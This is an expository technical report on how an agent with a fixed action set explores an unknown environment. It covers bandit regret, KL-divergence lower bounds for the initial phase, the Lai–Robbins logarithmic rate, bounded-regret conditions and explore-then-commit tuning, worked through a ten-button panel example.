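# How an agent with a fixed set of actions explores an environment it knows nothing about

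## The agent, its actions and what it does not know

Exploration means trying actions to find out what they do, instead of taking the one that already looks best. Anything that acts repeatedly without knowing how its surroundings will respond has to divide its time between the two. Examples are a doctor with two new drugs, a mouse in a maze and a program that picks adverts for a web page. An agent usually gives up some reward when it explores, but if it explores too little, it can settle on a poor action and never learn that a better one was available. Bandit theory covers this trade-off for choices without lasting effects, and reinforcement learning theory covers it where actions also change the agent's situation. Agent foundations, a younger field about what an ideal agent would do, covers it where the agent can assume almost nothing about its environment.

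Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* traces the mathematics to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who thought it cruel to run a medical trial without adjusting it when one drug already looked better. The name "bandit" came two decades later, from experiments by Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush. They ran mice through a T-shaped maze where the mice could not predict which end held food. In the version for human subjects, people chose between two levers on a machine, each with its own unknown payouts. The machine was called a "two-armed bandit", after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a casino slot machine.

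An agent might face a panel with ten unlabeled buttons, a small lamp and a slot that sometimes drops a coin. Numbering the buttons 1 to 10 from left to right gives the agent no information about what they do. At each step, the agent presses one button, sees whether the lamp lights up, and collects the coin if there is one. Pressing these buttons is all it can do, so its action set has size K = 10, and nothing it learns will change that.

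Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, build their definitions from a set of actions and a set of observations. A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. An environment is a function that takes a history and a new action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. A policy takes a history and returns a probability for each action. The reward is a number that depends on the action and the observation, here 1 for a coin and 0 for none. Abel and colleagues see no real distinction between an agent and its policy, since the policy already determines how the agent would act after any history. The lamp and coin together allow four observations, so with ten actions each step has 40 possible outcomes, and a policy must cover 40⁵, or about 102 million, possible histories of five steps.

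### Bandits, Markov decision processes and general environments

In a bandit, each of the panel's ten buttons drops a coin with its own fixed probability, and those ten probabilities are all there is to learn about the panel. A press doesn't affect later choices or payouts, so the agent never has to plan ahead. It only has to find the button most likely to drop a coin.

A Markov decision process adds states that the agent can see. Suppose the panel has a display showing a number from 1 to S. The chance of a coin and the next number then depend only on the number showing and the button pressed. The agent has to learn about S × K combinations of number and button instead of K buttons. More importantly, a press that is unlikely to produce a coin now can lead to more coins later. Lattimore and Szepesvári give an example with six states in a row and two actions. In the middle of the row, one action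 gives a reward of 1 and can move the agent down, while the other gives 0 and can move it up, towards a state whose actions give 10 and 12. An agent that chose by immediate reward would head down, away from the larger rewards and towards a trap, a state it can never leave, at the bottom.

In a general environment, the next observation may depend on the entire history. Button 4 might give a coin only if the agent has pressed 9 and then 2 since the last coin. Bandits and Markov decision processes are special cases. On a bandit panel, the agent can press button 4 a hundred times under the same conditions and average the results. In a general environment, the history grows with every step and never recurs, so no two presses are strictly trials of the same thing. Lattimore and Szepesvári remark that it becomes impossible to say much with too much generality, and most theorems therefore assume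 some structure.

### Regret

Theorists measure the cost of not knowing the environment by regret: the expected reward that the agent loses over T steps compared with the best policy for the environment it is actually in. For a bandit the best policy is to press the best button every time. If that button has mean reward μ⋆, and Xₜ is the reward at step t, the regret is

R(T) = T · μ⋆ − E[X₁ + X₂ + … + X_T]

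where E stands for the expected value. The same quantity has a form that is easier to use. Write Δₐ for the gap of button a, the difference between μ⋆ and the button's own mean, and Nₐ(T) for the number of times the agent presses it. Then

R(T) = Σₐ Δₐ · E[Nₐ(T)]

so that each press of a button costs its gap, and the total is the sum over buttons.

Suppose button 7 pays a coin with probability 0.9, button 2 with probability 0.6, and each of the other eight with probability 0.1. Their gaps are 0, 0.3 and 0.8. An agent presses every button once and then presses button 2 ten more times. Over these 20 steps, the eight poor buttons add 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 to the regret and the eleven presses of button 2 add 11 × 0.3 = 3.3, for a total of 9.7. Always pressing button 7 would earn 20 × 0.9 = 18 coins on average, and this agent earns 0.8 + 6.6 + 0.9 = 8.3 on average, so the difference is again 9.7.

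If the last ten presses depend on the earlier results, the agent stays on button 7 if its one trial paid and otherwise goes to button 2. The trial fails one time in ten, so the expected number of extra presses of button 2 drops from 10 to 1, and the regret drops to 6.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 7.0. An agent that pressed at random throughout would lose the average gap, 0.67, at every step. Its regret would reach 13.4 after 20 steps and keep rising at the same rate.

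The agent cannot do these sums, because they require the probabilities it lacks. Low regret on one panel also doesn't prove much, since every bandit has a policy with no regret, which is to always press the best button. An agent that always presses button 7 would have no regret on this panel, but on a panel where button 4 is best it would lose the same amount at every step. A good policy should keep regret small on every panel the agent might face. At a minimum, its regret should grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step approaches zero.

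### What having no model can mean

An agent may lack a model by having no beliefs at all. A rule such as "press at random" or "stay with a button until it fails" uses only the action set and the history, with no description of the panel. Such an agent can still do well or badly, but someone else has to specify the panels on which to judge it.

More often the theorist gives the agent a set of possible environments, which Lattimore and Szepesvári call the environment class, and tells it that the true one is among them. The larger the class, the less the agent knows. The structure of the class also affects how much the agent can learn from each action. If any combination of ten payout probabilities is possible, pressing one button reveals nothing about the other nine. But if a panel has two buttons, and the agent knows that one pays with probability θ and the other with probability 1 − θ, every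 press gives it information about both. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) discusses milder assumptions of this kind, such as that actions close to one another have similar mean rewards. The usual guarantees are for the worst environment in the class. They may greatly understate how well the agent will do if the bad environments almost never occur, and overstate it if the true environment is not quite in the class.

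A prior goes further and assigns a probability to each candidate. The natural measure of performance is then Bayesian regret, which is the regret averaged over the prior. Lattimore and Szepesvári write that once the prior and the number of steps are fixed, finding the best policy is just an optimisation problem. But Slivkins points out that the agent may not fully know the true prior, if it makes sense to speak of one.

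An agent can have a detailed and possibly correct picture of how such panels work and still have no reason to press one button over another. Suppose it considers ten candidates for a panel of ten buttons. In candidate 1, button 1 pays a coin with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1. In candidate 2, button 2 is the one that pays with probability 0.9, and so on. If the agent gives each candidate a probability of 0.1, it expects 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 coins from its first press, whichever button it picks. Pressing a random button and pressing the leftmost one are both good ways to break the tie.

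The first press breaks the tie between the buttons. Suppose the agent presses button 3 and gets a coin. By Bayes' rule, the probability of candidate 3 rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Another press of button 3 is now expected to yield 0.5 coins, compared with about 0.14 for any other button. If the agent had got no coin, the probability would have fallen to about 0.012, and button 3 would have become the worst choice.

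Some agents never find a reason to prefer one action to another. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts with some probability on every computable environment and maximises expected reward. They proved that if the agent cares only about its first m steps, there is a prior of this kind under which every policy is optimal, so its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. In the simplest version, with two actions, a random string of m bits in effect determines, at each step, whether the agent's action is swapped for the other before it reaches the environment. On the panel, it would be as if someone rewired the buttons at random before every press, so a coin from button 3 would carry no information about pressing button 3 again. Leike and Hutter call the choice behind this prior unnatural, and the theorem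 no longer holds if m grows while the prior stays fixed. Still, it shows that giving some probability to every computable environment does not guarantee that an agent will learn anything useful from experience.

### Knowledge that bears on a choice

This report calls knowledge actionable when it distinguishes between environments that require different actions, and so gives the agent a reason to prefer one action over another. This is a working definition, not an established term. In the ten-candidate example, the coin from button 3 gave the agent actionable knowledge because it was evidence for a panel on which button 3 is the right one to press.

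Suppose the lamp flashes in a complicated rhythm that has nothing to do with the buttons or coins. An agent might watch ten thousand flashes, work out the rhythm and predict every flash from then on. It would know far more about its environment but be no better at choosing a button. Now suppose another agent has two buttons and knows that one always pays and the other never does, but not which is which. After one press, it will know which button pays, even if that press pays nothing.

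Alex Flint has tried to define knowledge in terms of action. In a sequence of posts that opened with *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Flint looks for a physical test of whether knowledge is accumulating somewhere. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* tries a test in which an agent gets used to one environment and is then moved without warning into another. Its performance there is compared with how it would have done had it started there. Under this test, a larger drop in performance means the agent had accumulated more knowledge. A go-kart that uses a camera to plan a right-hand turn will do badly if the track suddenly bends left. A cruder kart that drives straight until it hits a wall will do no worse because of the switch. Adding a recorder that stores every sensor reading doesn't change the crude kart's score, because the stored readings don't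 affect its steering.

On the button panel, this test comes close to identifying actionable knowledge. An agent that has settled on button 7 does worse if someone swaps in a panel where button 4 is best, while an agent that has learned only the lamp's rhythm does not. But an agent that settled on a poor button after a few unlucky presses would also do worse after the swap, so the test detects commitment to a button, even if the choice is mistaken.

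Flint himself raises a different objection. A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depends on it, so by the test the ship holds no knowledge, yet Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that the map is knowledge. One commenter replied that by the same argument the kart's recorder would count as knowledge too, since anyone could fetch and read it, and proposed separating the knowledge a thing contains from the knowledge a given agent can get out of it. Flint's objection seems right about knowledge in general, but it does not affect the narrower notion of actionable knowledge, because the map is not actionable for an agent that cannot reach it.

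Another commenter offered a model from economics that suits the panel better. In it, the agent picks an action for every way the world might be, but must pick the same action in any two worlds it cannot tell apart. If the two worlds share a best button, the agent loses nothing by this constraint and would gain nothing by telling them apart, however much they differ in other ways. If they have no best button in common, the agent loses reward in at least one of them, and evidence that distinguishes them is actionable. Whether a fact is actionable can therefore change. If the lamp turned out to signal which button was about to give a reward, the earlier study of its rhythm might become useful.

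### How much one observation is worth

The standard measure of how quickly evidence comes in is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, and a rival hypothesis puts the probability at q. After each toss one can ask how much more probable the truth made that result than the rival did, and take the logarithm of the ratio. The divergence is the average of that logarithm over tosses of the real coin:

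kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the rival hypothesis is that it is fair. Each head adds ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 to the log odds in favour of the truth, and each tail subtracts 0.223. The average gain per toss is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.020. Starting from even odds, reaching 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, roughly 3, which takes around 150 tosses. If the coin lands heads only 55% of the time, the average gain falls to 0.005 and the same odds take around 600 tosses, so halving the difference between the coins quadruples the number of tosses. This average gain is called the divergence. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, show that it is at least 2(p − q)² and at most (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), where p is the true probability of heads and q is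 the rival's. For similar coins, it therefore shrinks with the square of the difference.

Swapping p and q can change the divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The divergence is infinite when something that does happen has probability zero under the rival, as with the button that either always gives a reward or never does, where one press was enough to tell which.

The divergence depends on which button the agent presses. Suppose two candidate panels agree about nine buttons and differ only on button 7. Pressing any of the nine yields a divergence of zero, so even a thousand such presses don't help the agent tell the panels apart. Only pressing button 7 does, and as the difference between its payouts on the two panels shrinks, the rate at which the agent can distinguish them falls with the square of that difference. The lamp may provide plenty of evidence at every step,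 but only about the lamp. The number of informative presses the agent needs and what it loses while collecting them determine the length of the initial phase.

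## The early phase in which good and bad actions look alike

Suppose nine buttons pay a coin with probability 0.50 and the tenth pays with probability 0.51. An agent can press buttons thousands of times before the tenth stands out, and until then it presses that button hardly more often than it would by chance. Bandit theorists had long believed that regret must rise almost linearly during this phase, but had proved this only for limited classes of bandits or specially chosen hard cases. In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018) proved it for bandits in general, under mild conditions on the policy.

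Garivier and colleagues distinguish three phases. In the initial phase, the agent presses all the buttons about equally often, and regret grows almost in proportion to time. In the transition that follows, the agent has enough results to detect differences between the buttons. In the final phase, it has estimated the payouts with high confidence, and its occasional presses of inferior buttons only confirm those estimates. Regret then grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Most of the theory had concentrated on this final phase, but they warn that many applications never reach it, especially those with many actions.

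Their first simulation has six actions that give a reward with probabilities 0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005. The agent follows Thompson sampling, a policy from Thompson's 1933 article. It keeps a probability distribution over each action's reward probability, draws one value at random from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. Averaged over 500 runs, its regret rose almost linearly at first and stayed far below the logarithmic curve that the classical theory gives as a minimum when the number of rounds is large.

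The agent could fall below this "minimum" because the curve isn't a true lower limit on the loss when T is small. For these six actions, the curve is about 16.3 × ln T, or 75 coins after 100 steps. An agent that acts at random loses only 0.027 coins per step on average, or 2.7 coins after 100 steps. The curve stays above the random agent's average loss for roughly the first 5,200 steps.

### Evidence limits how differently an agent can act

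All the proofs start from one inequality. Take a real panel and an altered one, and let the same policy loose on both for T steps. Let Z be any number between 0 and 1 that can be calculated from the record of presses and results, such as the share of presses that went to button 4. Then

Σₐ E[Nₐ(T)] · KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ) ≥ kl(E[Z], E′[Z])

Here νₐ and ν′ₐ are the payout distributions of button a on the real and the altered panel, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and E and E′ are expected values on the two panels. The left side is the total evidence the agent can expect to collect, which is the number of presses of each button times the evidence per press. The right side measures how differently the agent acts on the two panels. An agent that has collected little evidence to distinguish the panels must therefore act similarly on both.

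The proof has two steps. First, the evidence in the whole record is the sum of the evidence from each press. Only the payouts contribute to this sum, because the policy is the same on both panels. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove this and call it the divergence decomposition. Second, Z is a summary of the record, and a summary cannot contain more evidence than the record itself, so the divergence for Z is at most the divergence for the whole record.

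To apply the inequality to an inferior button a, imagine changing that button alone, so that it pays very slightly more often than the best one. For buttons that pay a coin or nothing, the divergence between the old and new payouts is then practically D = kl(μₐ, μ⋆), where μₐ is the button's real payout rate and μ⋆ is the best rate on the panel. Let x be the expected share of presses that button a gets on the real panel, and y its share on the altered one. No other button has changed, so only button a contributes evidence:

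xT · D ≥ kl(x, y)

On the altered panel, button a is the best button. Any policy that does at least as well as random pressing gives it a share of at least 1/K there, so y ≥ 1/K. If x is also at least 1/K, the agent presses button a as often as it would at random, and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise x is below 1/K, and replacing y with 1/K can only bring the two shares closer together and make the divergence smaller:

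xT · D ≥ kl(x, 1/K)

The right side is at least (K/2)(1/K − x)², which for more than four buttons is a sharper estimate than the general 2(p − q)². The left side is at most TD/K, because x is below 1/K. Combining the two and solving for x gives

x ≥ (1/K) · (1 − √(2TD))

If T is at most 1/(8D), the square root is at most one half, so the agent presses button a at least T/(2K) times on average. This is at least half as often as it would by pressing at random.

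### Which policies the bounds cover

This argument applies only to policies that press the best button at least T/K times on average, on every panel and for every T. Without a condition like this, the bound would be false, because a policy that always presses button 1 loses no reward on panels where button 1 is best. The condition excludes this policy because it never presses the best button on the other panels.

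Garivier and colleagues write that every well-performing policy they could think of meets their conditions. Their examples include Thompson sampling and UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which presses the button whose payout rate could plausibly be the highest given the results so far. To meet the conditions strictly, an agent that begins by trying each button once must do so in a random order. If it always went from left to right, the tenth button would have had less than its share after the first press.

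One weakness of the bound is that 1/(8D) doesn't depend on the number of buttons. If an agent spreads its presses evenly over ten buttons, each gets only a tenth of them, so we would expect the initial phase to last ten times as long as with a single button to test. The proof doesn't establish this because reducing a button's share from one tenth to almost nothing is a small change in behaviour, and the inequality allows small changes on little evidence.

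Comparing button a directly with the best button brings the number of buttons back in. This time the altered panel makes button a an exact copy of the best one. A policy that goes by payouts and not by labels must treat the two copies alike, so on average each gets half of the presses that go to the pair. (This symmetry between identical best buttons is the only condition needed.) Moving far from an even split is a large change in behaviour and requires more evidence. It follows that while T is at most K/(32D), one of two things holds. Either the agent presses button a at least T/K times on average, or

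E[ max(Nₐ(T), 1) / max(N⋆(T), 1) ] ≥ 1/2

where N⋆(T) is the number of presses of the best button. In this sense, the agent presses the inferior button at least half as often as the best one. But the bound concerns the average of a ratio, which a few unusual runs can dominate. A ratio of 5 in one run out of ten, and close to 0 in the other nine, would be enough to satisfy it.

A third result covers the inferior buttons together. It assumes the same symmetry, and also that the agent presses the best button at least as often when the other buttons get worse. If there is a single best button and T is at most K/(8D), where D is the divergence between the worst button and the best, then the inferior buttons together get at least half the presses they would get if the agent pressed at random.

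### A phase that is long but cheap

On the panel with nine buttons at 0.50 and one at 0.51, the divergence is

kl(0.50, 0.51) = 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.51) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.49) ≈ 0.0002

For the first 625 presses, each inferior button gets at least half its random share, which comes to about 31 presses each by the end. The comparison with the best button holds up to about 1,560 presses, and the result for the inferior buttons together holds up to about 6,250. By then, the agent has pressed inferior buttons at least 2,800 times on average.

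These figures are minimums, and the phase probably lasts longer. Garivier and colleagues ran Thompson sampling 1,000 times on two buttons that pay with probabilities 0.50 and 0.49, for which 1/(8D) is again about 625. The number of presses of the worse button stayed between half its random share and the full share, as the theorem requires, for longer than the theorem guarantees. They also tried seven buttons with payout rates from 0.043 to 0.05, where the guarantee for the worst button runs to about 231 presses. In that time the agent collects only about 11 coins on average from all seven buttons, which helps explain why it can't yet rank them.

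An agent loses little by confusing buttons that pay almost equally. If it presses at random on the ten-button panel, it loses 0.009 coins per press, or about 56 coins over 6,250 presses, out of a best possible total of nearly 3,190. The table shows how the length of the phase and the coins lost during it change with the gap if the other nine buttons still pay with probability 0.50. The last column multiplies the gap by the smallest number of inferior presses that the theorem allows.

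| Gap of the nine inferior buttons | Presses for which the joint bound holds | Loss per random press | Regret by then, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61 | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 6,250 | 0.009 | 28 |
| 0.001 | 625,000 | 0.0009 | 281 |

When the gap is ten times smaller, each press loses a tenth as much reward, but the phase lasts a hundred times as long because the divergence shrinks with the square of the gap. The total regret is therefore ten times higher, and grows roughly as K/Δ. But an agent with only T steps loses at most Δ per step, or TΔ altogether, so its regret can't grow without limit. Regret is largest when K/Δ equals TΔ, which gives a gap of √(K/T) and a regret of about √(KT).

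This balance is behind the worst-case lower bound, which dates from work by Peter Auer and colleagues. For any policy whatsoever, and payouts between 0 and 1, there is a panel on which the regret is at least

(1/20) · min(√(KT), T)

The argument requires no assumptions about the policy, because the bandit problem is chosen in response to it. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe this as a game in which an opponent reads the policy, then picks the problem.

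Suppose the agent has ten buttons and 100,000 steps. The antagonist starts with a panel on which every button pays with probability 0.5. Under any policy, at least one button gets no more than 10,000 presses on average. The antagonist raises that button's payout rate to 0.5025. By the estimate 2(p − q)², each press of it then yields only 0.0000125 of evidence, so 10,000 presses yield 0.125. By the inequality, the button's share of presses can differ between the two panels by at most 0.25. It therefore gets at most 35% of the presses on the raised panel, and the agent makes at least 65,000 presses of other buttons, losing 0.0025 coins on each. The agent's regret is at least 162 coins, compared with 225 for pressing at random throughout, so the initial phase in effect lasts all 100,000 steps.

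No lower bound can be of higher order than √(KT), because some policies have regret that never exceeds a constant times √(KT). Audibert and Bubeck showed this in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits* by removing a logarithmic factor from the earlier upper bounds. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves two guarantees for a single UCB policy, one of order log(T)/Δ for each inferior action and one of order √(KT log T) whatever the gaps are. The second follows from the first by splitting the actions at a threshold, since actions with gaps below it add little regret per step and the rest can quickly be identified as inferior. The two guarantees are compatible because 1/Δ grows without limit as the gap shrinks, so the logarithmic guarantee is of little use when the gap is tiny.

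### The logarithm of the last phase

For the final phase, the basic law is a theorem that T. L. Lai and Herbert Robbins published in 1985. It applies to policies that Lattimore and Szepesvári call consistent, meaning that on every panel in the class their regret eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of T. For buttons that pay a coin or nothing, the ratio R(T)/ln T is then, in the limit of large T, at least

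Σₐ Δₐ / kl(μₐ, μ⋆)

where the sum runs over the inferior buttons.

Garivier and colleagues derive this in a few lines from the inequality they use for the initial phase. They again change one inferior button to make it the best. Under a consistent policy, this button's share of the presses must approach 1 on the altered panel and 0 on the real one, and the divergence between the two shares grows like ln T. The agent needs that much evidence to act so differently, and each press of the button supplies only kl(μₐ, μ⋆), so it has to press the button about ln T / kl(μₐ, μ⋆) times.

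The same logarithm appeared in the coin example, where the number of flips needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 was ln 20 divided by the divergence. An agent that settled for 20 to 1 and never checked again would have a fixed chance of being stuck on the wrong button, and its regret would grow linearly. A mistake that lasts for T steps adds regret proportional to T, so the agent needs odds of about T to 1 to keep the expected regret from such a mistake small. As T grows, the agent must keep checking, though less and less often.

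On the ten-button panel, the formula gives each inferior button about 5,000 × ln T presses and a total regret of about 450 × ln T. Random pressing produces less regret than this for the first 670,000 presses or so, so the formula can't describe anything that happens before then. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that a policy could press button 1 for the first 10¹⁰⁰ steps and still be consistent. Garivier and colleagues have to subtract a term of order ln(ln T) from the number of presses in their version of the formula for finite T. This term becomes negligible compared with ln T only very slowly.

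In *UCB Revisited*, Auer and Ortner modified UCB and lowered its upper bound on regret from order K log(T)/Δ to order K log(TΔ²)/Δ, which is closer to the shape of the whole regret curve. The new logarithm is positive only once T exceeds 1/Δ², which is 10,000 presses for a gap of 0.01. So the logarithmic growth starts to matter after on the order of 1/Δ² presses, the same scale as the length of the initial phase.

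Limiting worst-case regret doesn't let an agent avoid logarithmic growth in regret, either. Lattimore and Szepesvári show this for buttons with normally distributed payouts. If a policy's regret never exceeds a constant times √T on any panel similar to the real one, its regret on the real panel must still grow at no less than about half the Lai–Robbins rate.

### When regret stops growing

Regret grows logarithmically because the agent must keep checking the other actions, but some advance knowledge makes this unnecessary. Lai and Robbins noticed in 1984 that regret could then stay below a fixed limit forever. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) gives simple policies that achieve this when the agent knows the mean reward of the best action and a lower bound on the smallest gap.

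An agent has two buttons and knows that one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.50, but not which is which. It first presses each button once. From then on, it repeatedly checks which button has the higher average reward so far. If that average is above 0.505, halfway between the two known probabilities, the agent presses that button. Otherwise, it presses both once before checking again.

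This policy makes only a limited number of mistakes, however long it runs. After t presses, the chance that the inferior button's average is still above the halfway mark is at most exp(−tΔ²/8), and these chances add up to no more than 8/Δ² over all t. The same bound holds for the chance that the best button's average is below the mark, in which case the agent presses both. Counting the first try, the agent presses the inferior button at most 1 + 16/Δ² times on average, so its regret never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ. For a gap of 0.01, the limit is about 1,600 coins.

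In an ordinary bandit, an agent whose favourite button gives a reward 51% of the time can't rule out that another gives one 52% of the time, so it has to go back and check. If it knows that 51% is the best rate on the panel, it doesn't need to compare a button that keeps giving rewards at that rate with the others. With more than two buttons, Bubeck and colleagues let the agent choose at random whenever every average is too low, favouring the buttons that have come closest to the known best rate. Each inferior button then adds at most Δ + (32/Δ) · ln(7/ε) to the regret, where Δ is the gap between its rate and the best rate, and ε is the known lower bound on these gaps. A very cautious choice of ε therefore increases this limit by only a logarithmic factor.

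Knowing the gap without the best mean isn't enough to keep regret bounded. Bubeck and colleagues consider two buttons. One always gives 0, and the other gives noisy rewards with a mean of either Δ or −Δ. Pressing the steady button reveals nothing about which case holds, so the agent has to keep returning to the noisy one. In one of the two cases, its regret after T presses is at least ln(TΔ²/2)/(4Δ), which grows without limit as T increases.

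It is less clear how much it helps to know only the best mean. The 2013 paper included a theorem that, without knowledge of the gap, regret multiplied by Δ must grow logarithmically for some value of Δ. Bubeck and colleagues have since added a note that the proof is incorrect and that they don't know whether the theorem is true. Garivier and colleagues showed that knowing the best mean is enough to keep regret bounded for any fixed panel. Their upper bound is of order ln(1/Δ)/Δ for each inferior button, while the lower bound they proved is of order 1/Δ, so knowing the best mean alone may or may not be as good as knowing both the best mean and the gap.

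Free information can have the same effect as advance knowledge. In *Bandits with Side Observations*, Degenne, Garcelon and Perchet (2018) studied an agent that occasionally receives an extra observation that does not add to its regret. However rare these observations are, the agent can keep its total regret below a fixed bound forever. Each inferior action contributes a term of order log(1/ε)/Δ to this bound, where ε is now the frequency of the free observations.

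Even an agent with all this help loses reward in the initial phase. Bubeck and colleagues considered an agent that knows both means but not which button has which, and that sees both buttons' payouts at every step. With normally distributed payouts of variance 1, its regret can still reach at least about 1/(4Δ) on one of the two possible panels, because the early results are too noisy to show which button is better.

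## Exploring for a fixed time and then committing

An agent can decide in advance how long to explore. It tries each of its K actions m times, compares the average rewards, and from then on takes the action with the highest average, whatever rewards follow. Theorists call this strategy explore-then-commit. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) gives the example of a company that shows users two versions of its website for a while and then displays the more profitable one for the rest of the month. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári, Anscombe had largely solved the explore-then-commit problem for medical trials with normally distributed outcomes by 1963.

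### The cost of exploring and the cost of a wrong choice

Suppose the agent has two actions whose rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, and whose means differ by the gap Δ. During the first 2m steps it takes the worse action m times, which costs mΔ. If it then commits to the better action, it loses nothing more. If it commits to the worse one, it loses Δ at each of the T − 2m steps that remain. The regret is therefore

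R(T) = mΔ + (T − 2m) · Δ · P(wrong)

The agent commits wrongly when the worse action happens to have the higher average after m tries of each. The difference between the two averages is itself normally distributed, with mean Δ and variance 2/m, so

P(wrong) = Φ(−Δ√(m/2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

In an example with a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 steps, the noise in a single reward is five times as large as the gap, so after one try of each action, the worse one has given the higher reward 44% of the time. The table shows the results for longer exploration phases.

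| Tries of each action | Chance of a wrong commitment | Cost of exploring | Expected cost of a wrong commitment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 10 | 314 | 324 |
| 283 | 0.9% | 57 | 16 | 73 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 8 billion | 400 | 0 | 400 |

### The best length when the agent knows the gap

One more try of each action costs Δ. It is worth making as long as it reduces the expected cost of a wrong commitment by more than Δ, so at the best m the two amounts are equal. Garivier and colleagues simplify the sum slightly by writing T for T − 2m. Differentiating then gives the condition

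TΔ · e^(−mΔ²/4) = 4√(πm)

The unknown m appears both inside the exponential and outside it, so ordinary algebra cannot isolate it. But squaring both sides and writing w for mΔ²/2 turns the condition into

w · eʷ = T²Δ⁴/(32π)

The Lambert function W solves equations of this form. W(y) is the number that gives y when multiplied by its own exponential. For example, W(e) = 1 because 1 × e¹ = e, and W(14.8) is about 2 because 2 × e² is about 14.8. The best number of tries is then

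m = 2W(T²Δ⁴/(32π))/Δ²

rounded up to a whole number. In the example, T²Δ⁴/(32π) is about 1,592 and W(1,592) is about 5.642. Dividing 2 × 5.642 by 0.04 gives 282.1, so the agent should try each action 283 times. Because of the simplification, this is a little too many. The exact minimum is at about 279 tries, but the regret there is only about 0.02 lower.

For large y, W(y) grows a little more slowly than the logarithm of y, so the best m depends only weakly on the number of steps. Doubling T from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the best m from 283 to 342. Keeping T at 10,000 and halving the gap to 0.1 raises it from 283 to 677, because the agent needs more evidence to tell the actions apart.

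As T grows, the ratio of m to 4 ln(T)/Δ² approaches 1, as does the ratio of the regret to 4 ln(T)/Δ. The chance of a wrong commitment falls roughly like e^(−mΔ²/4), and the agent has to bring it down to about 1/T because the mistake would last for nearly T steps. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) derives the same constant, 4, as a lower limit for phases of fixed length. It adds up the regret on a panel and on its mirror image, where the two actions' payouts are swapped. A decision rule that favours one action makes fewer mistakes on one panel but more on the other, so favouring an action can't reduce the total for long.

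At 10,000 steps, though, 4 ln(T)/Δ is 184, far above the actual regret of 73. Garivier and colleagues prove that the tuned strategy's regret falls further below this expression as T grows, even though the ratio between them approaches 1. Their bound for finite T is much closer, at about 77. They also show that the regret never exceeds 2.04√T + Δ, whatever the gap. An agent that knows the gap can therefore match the square-root order of the worst-case lower bound with this strategy.

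### Too short is worse than too long

With 50 tries of each action, the agent's average regret of 324 comes from two very different outcomes. In 84% of runs it picks the better action and loses only 10. In the other 16% it picks the worse one and loses 1,990, almost as much as if it had taken the worse action from the start. With 2,000 tries of each, it picks the better action in practically every run and loses 400, which is several times more than necessary.

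Near the optimum, too, shortening the exploration phase adds much more regret than lengthening it by the same amount. Cutting 233 tries of each action, from 283 to 50, adds about 251 to the regret. Lengthening the phase by 233 tries of each action adds only about 31, because the extra tries add 47 but remove nearly all the remaining risk of a wrong choice.

If the agent has a million steps instead of 10,000, the regret with 50 tries rises to about 31,700, while the regret with 2,000 tries is still 400. This is because the regret from exploring depends on m and not on T, but a wrong commitment adds Δ at every remaining step.

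This asymmetry holds only while the exploration phase takes up a modest share of the run. An agent that alternates between the actions for all 10,000 steps has a regret of 1,000, more than the 888 it would lose by trying each action once and then committing.

### When the agent doesn't know the gap

An agent can use the formula for m only if it knows Δ, and an agent with no model of its environment would rarely know Δ. The next table gives the regret over 10,000 steps for three gaps. The last column uses the m from the formula for each gap.

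| Gap | 50 tries | 283 tries | 2,000 tries | Tries tuned to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 201 | 144 | 117 | 102 (1,163 tries) |
| 0.2 | 324 | 73 | 400 | 73 (283 tries) |
| 1 | 50 | 283 | 2,000 | 26 (23 tries) |

No single exploration length does well in every row. An agent that tries each action 2,000 times keeps exploring long after it has enough evidence when the gap is 1, since a few dozen tries are enough. When the gap is 0.05, an agent that stops after 50 tries is choosing almost at random.

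To find the best length for the worst case, suppose the agent knows only that the gap is at most 1. Exploring then costs at most m. The expected cost of a wrong commitment is at most TΔ · Φ(−Δ√(m/2)), which is small for tiny gaps, because the mistake is cheap, and small for large gaps, because the mistake is unlikely. It peaks in between, at a gap of about 1.06/√m, where it equals about 0.24 · T/√m. So whatever the gap,

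R(T) ≤ m + 0.24 · T/√m

A longer exploration phase raises m and lowers T/√m. The best compromise is m ≈ 0.24 · T^(2/3), which keeps the regret below about 0.73 · T^(2/3). Over 10,000 steps, the agent would try each action 113 times and have a regret of at most about 340.

No other fixed length of exploration can improve on this rate. If m is much larger than T^(2/3), the regret from exploration alone exceeds T^(2/3) when the gap is 1. If m is much smaller, a gap of about 1/√m gives the agent roughly a one in four chance of committing to the worse action. The resulting regret is of order T/√m, which is also more than T^(2/3). The bound also requires some limit on the gap, since the agent has to try the worse action at least once. Lattimore and Szepesvári set an exercise to show that the gap must multiply T^(2/3) in the bound and cannot just be added to it.

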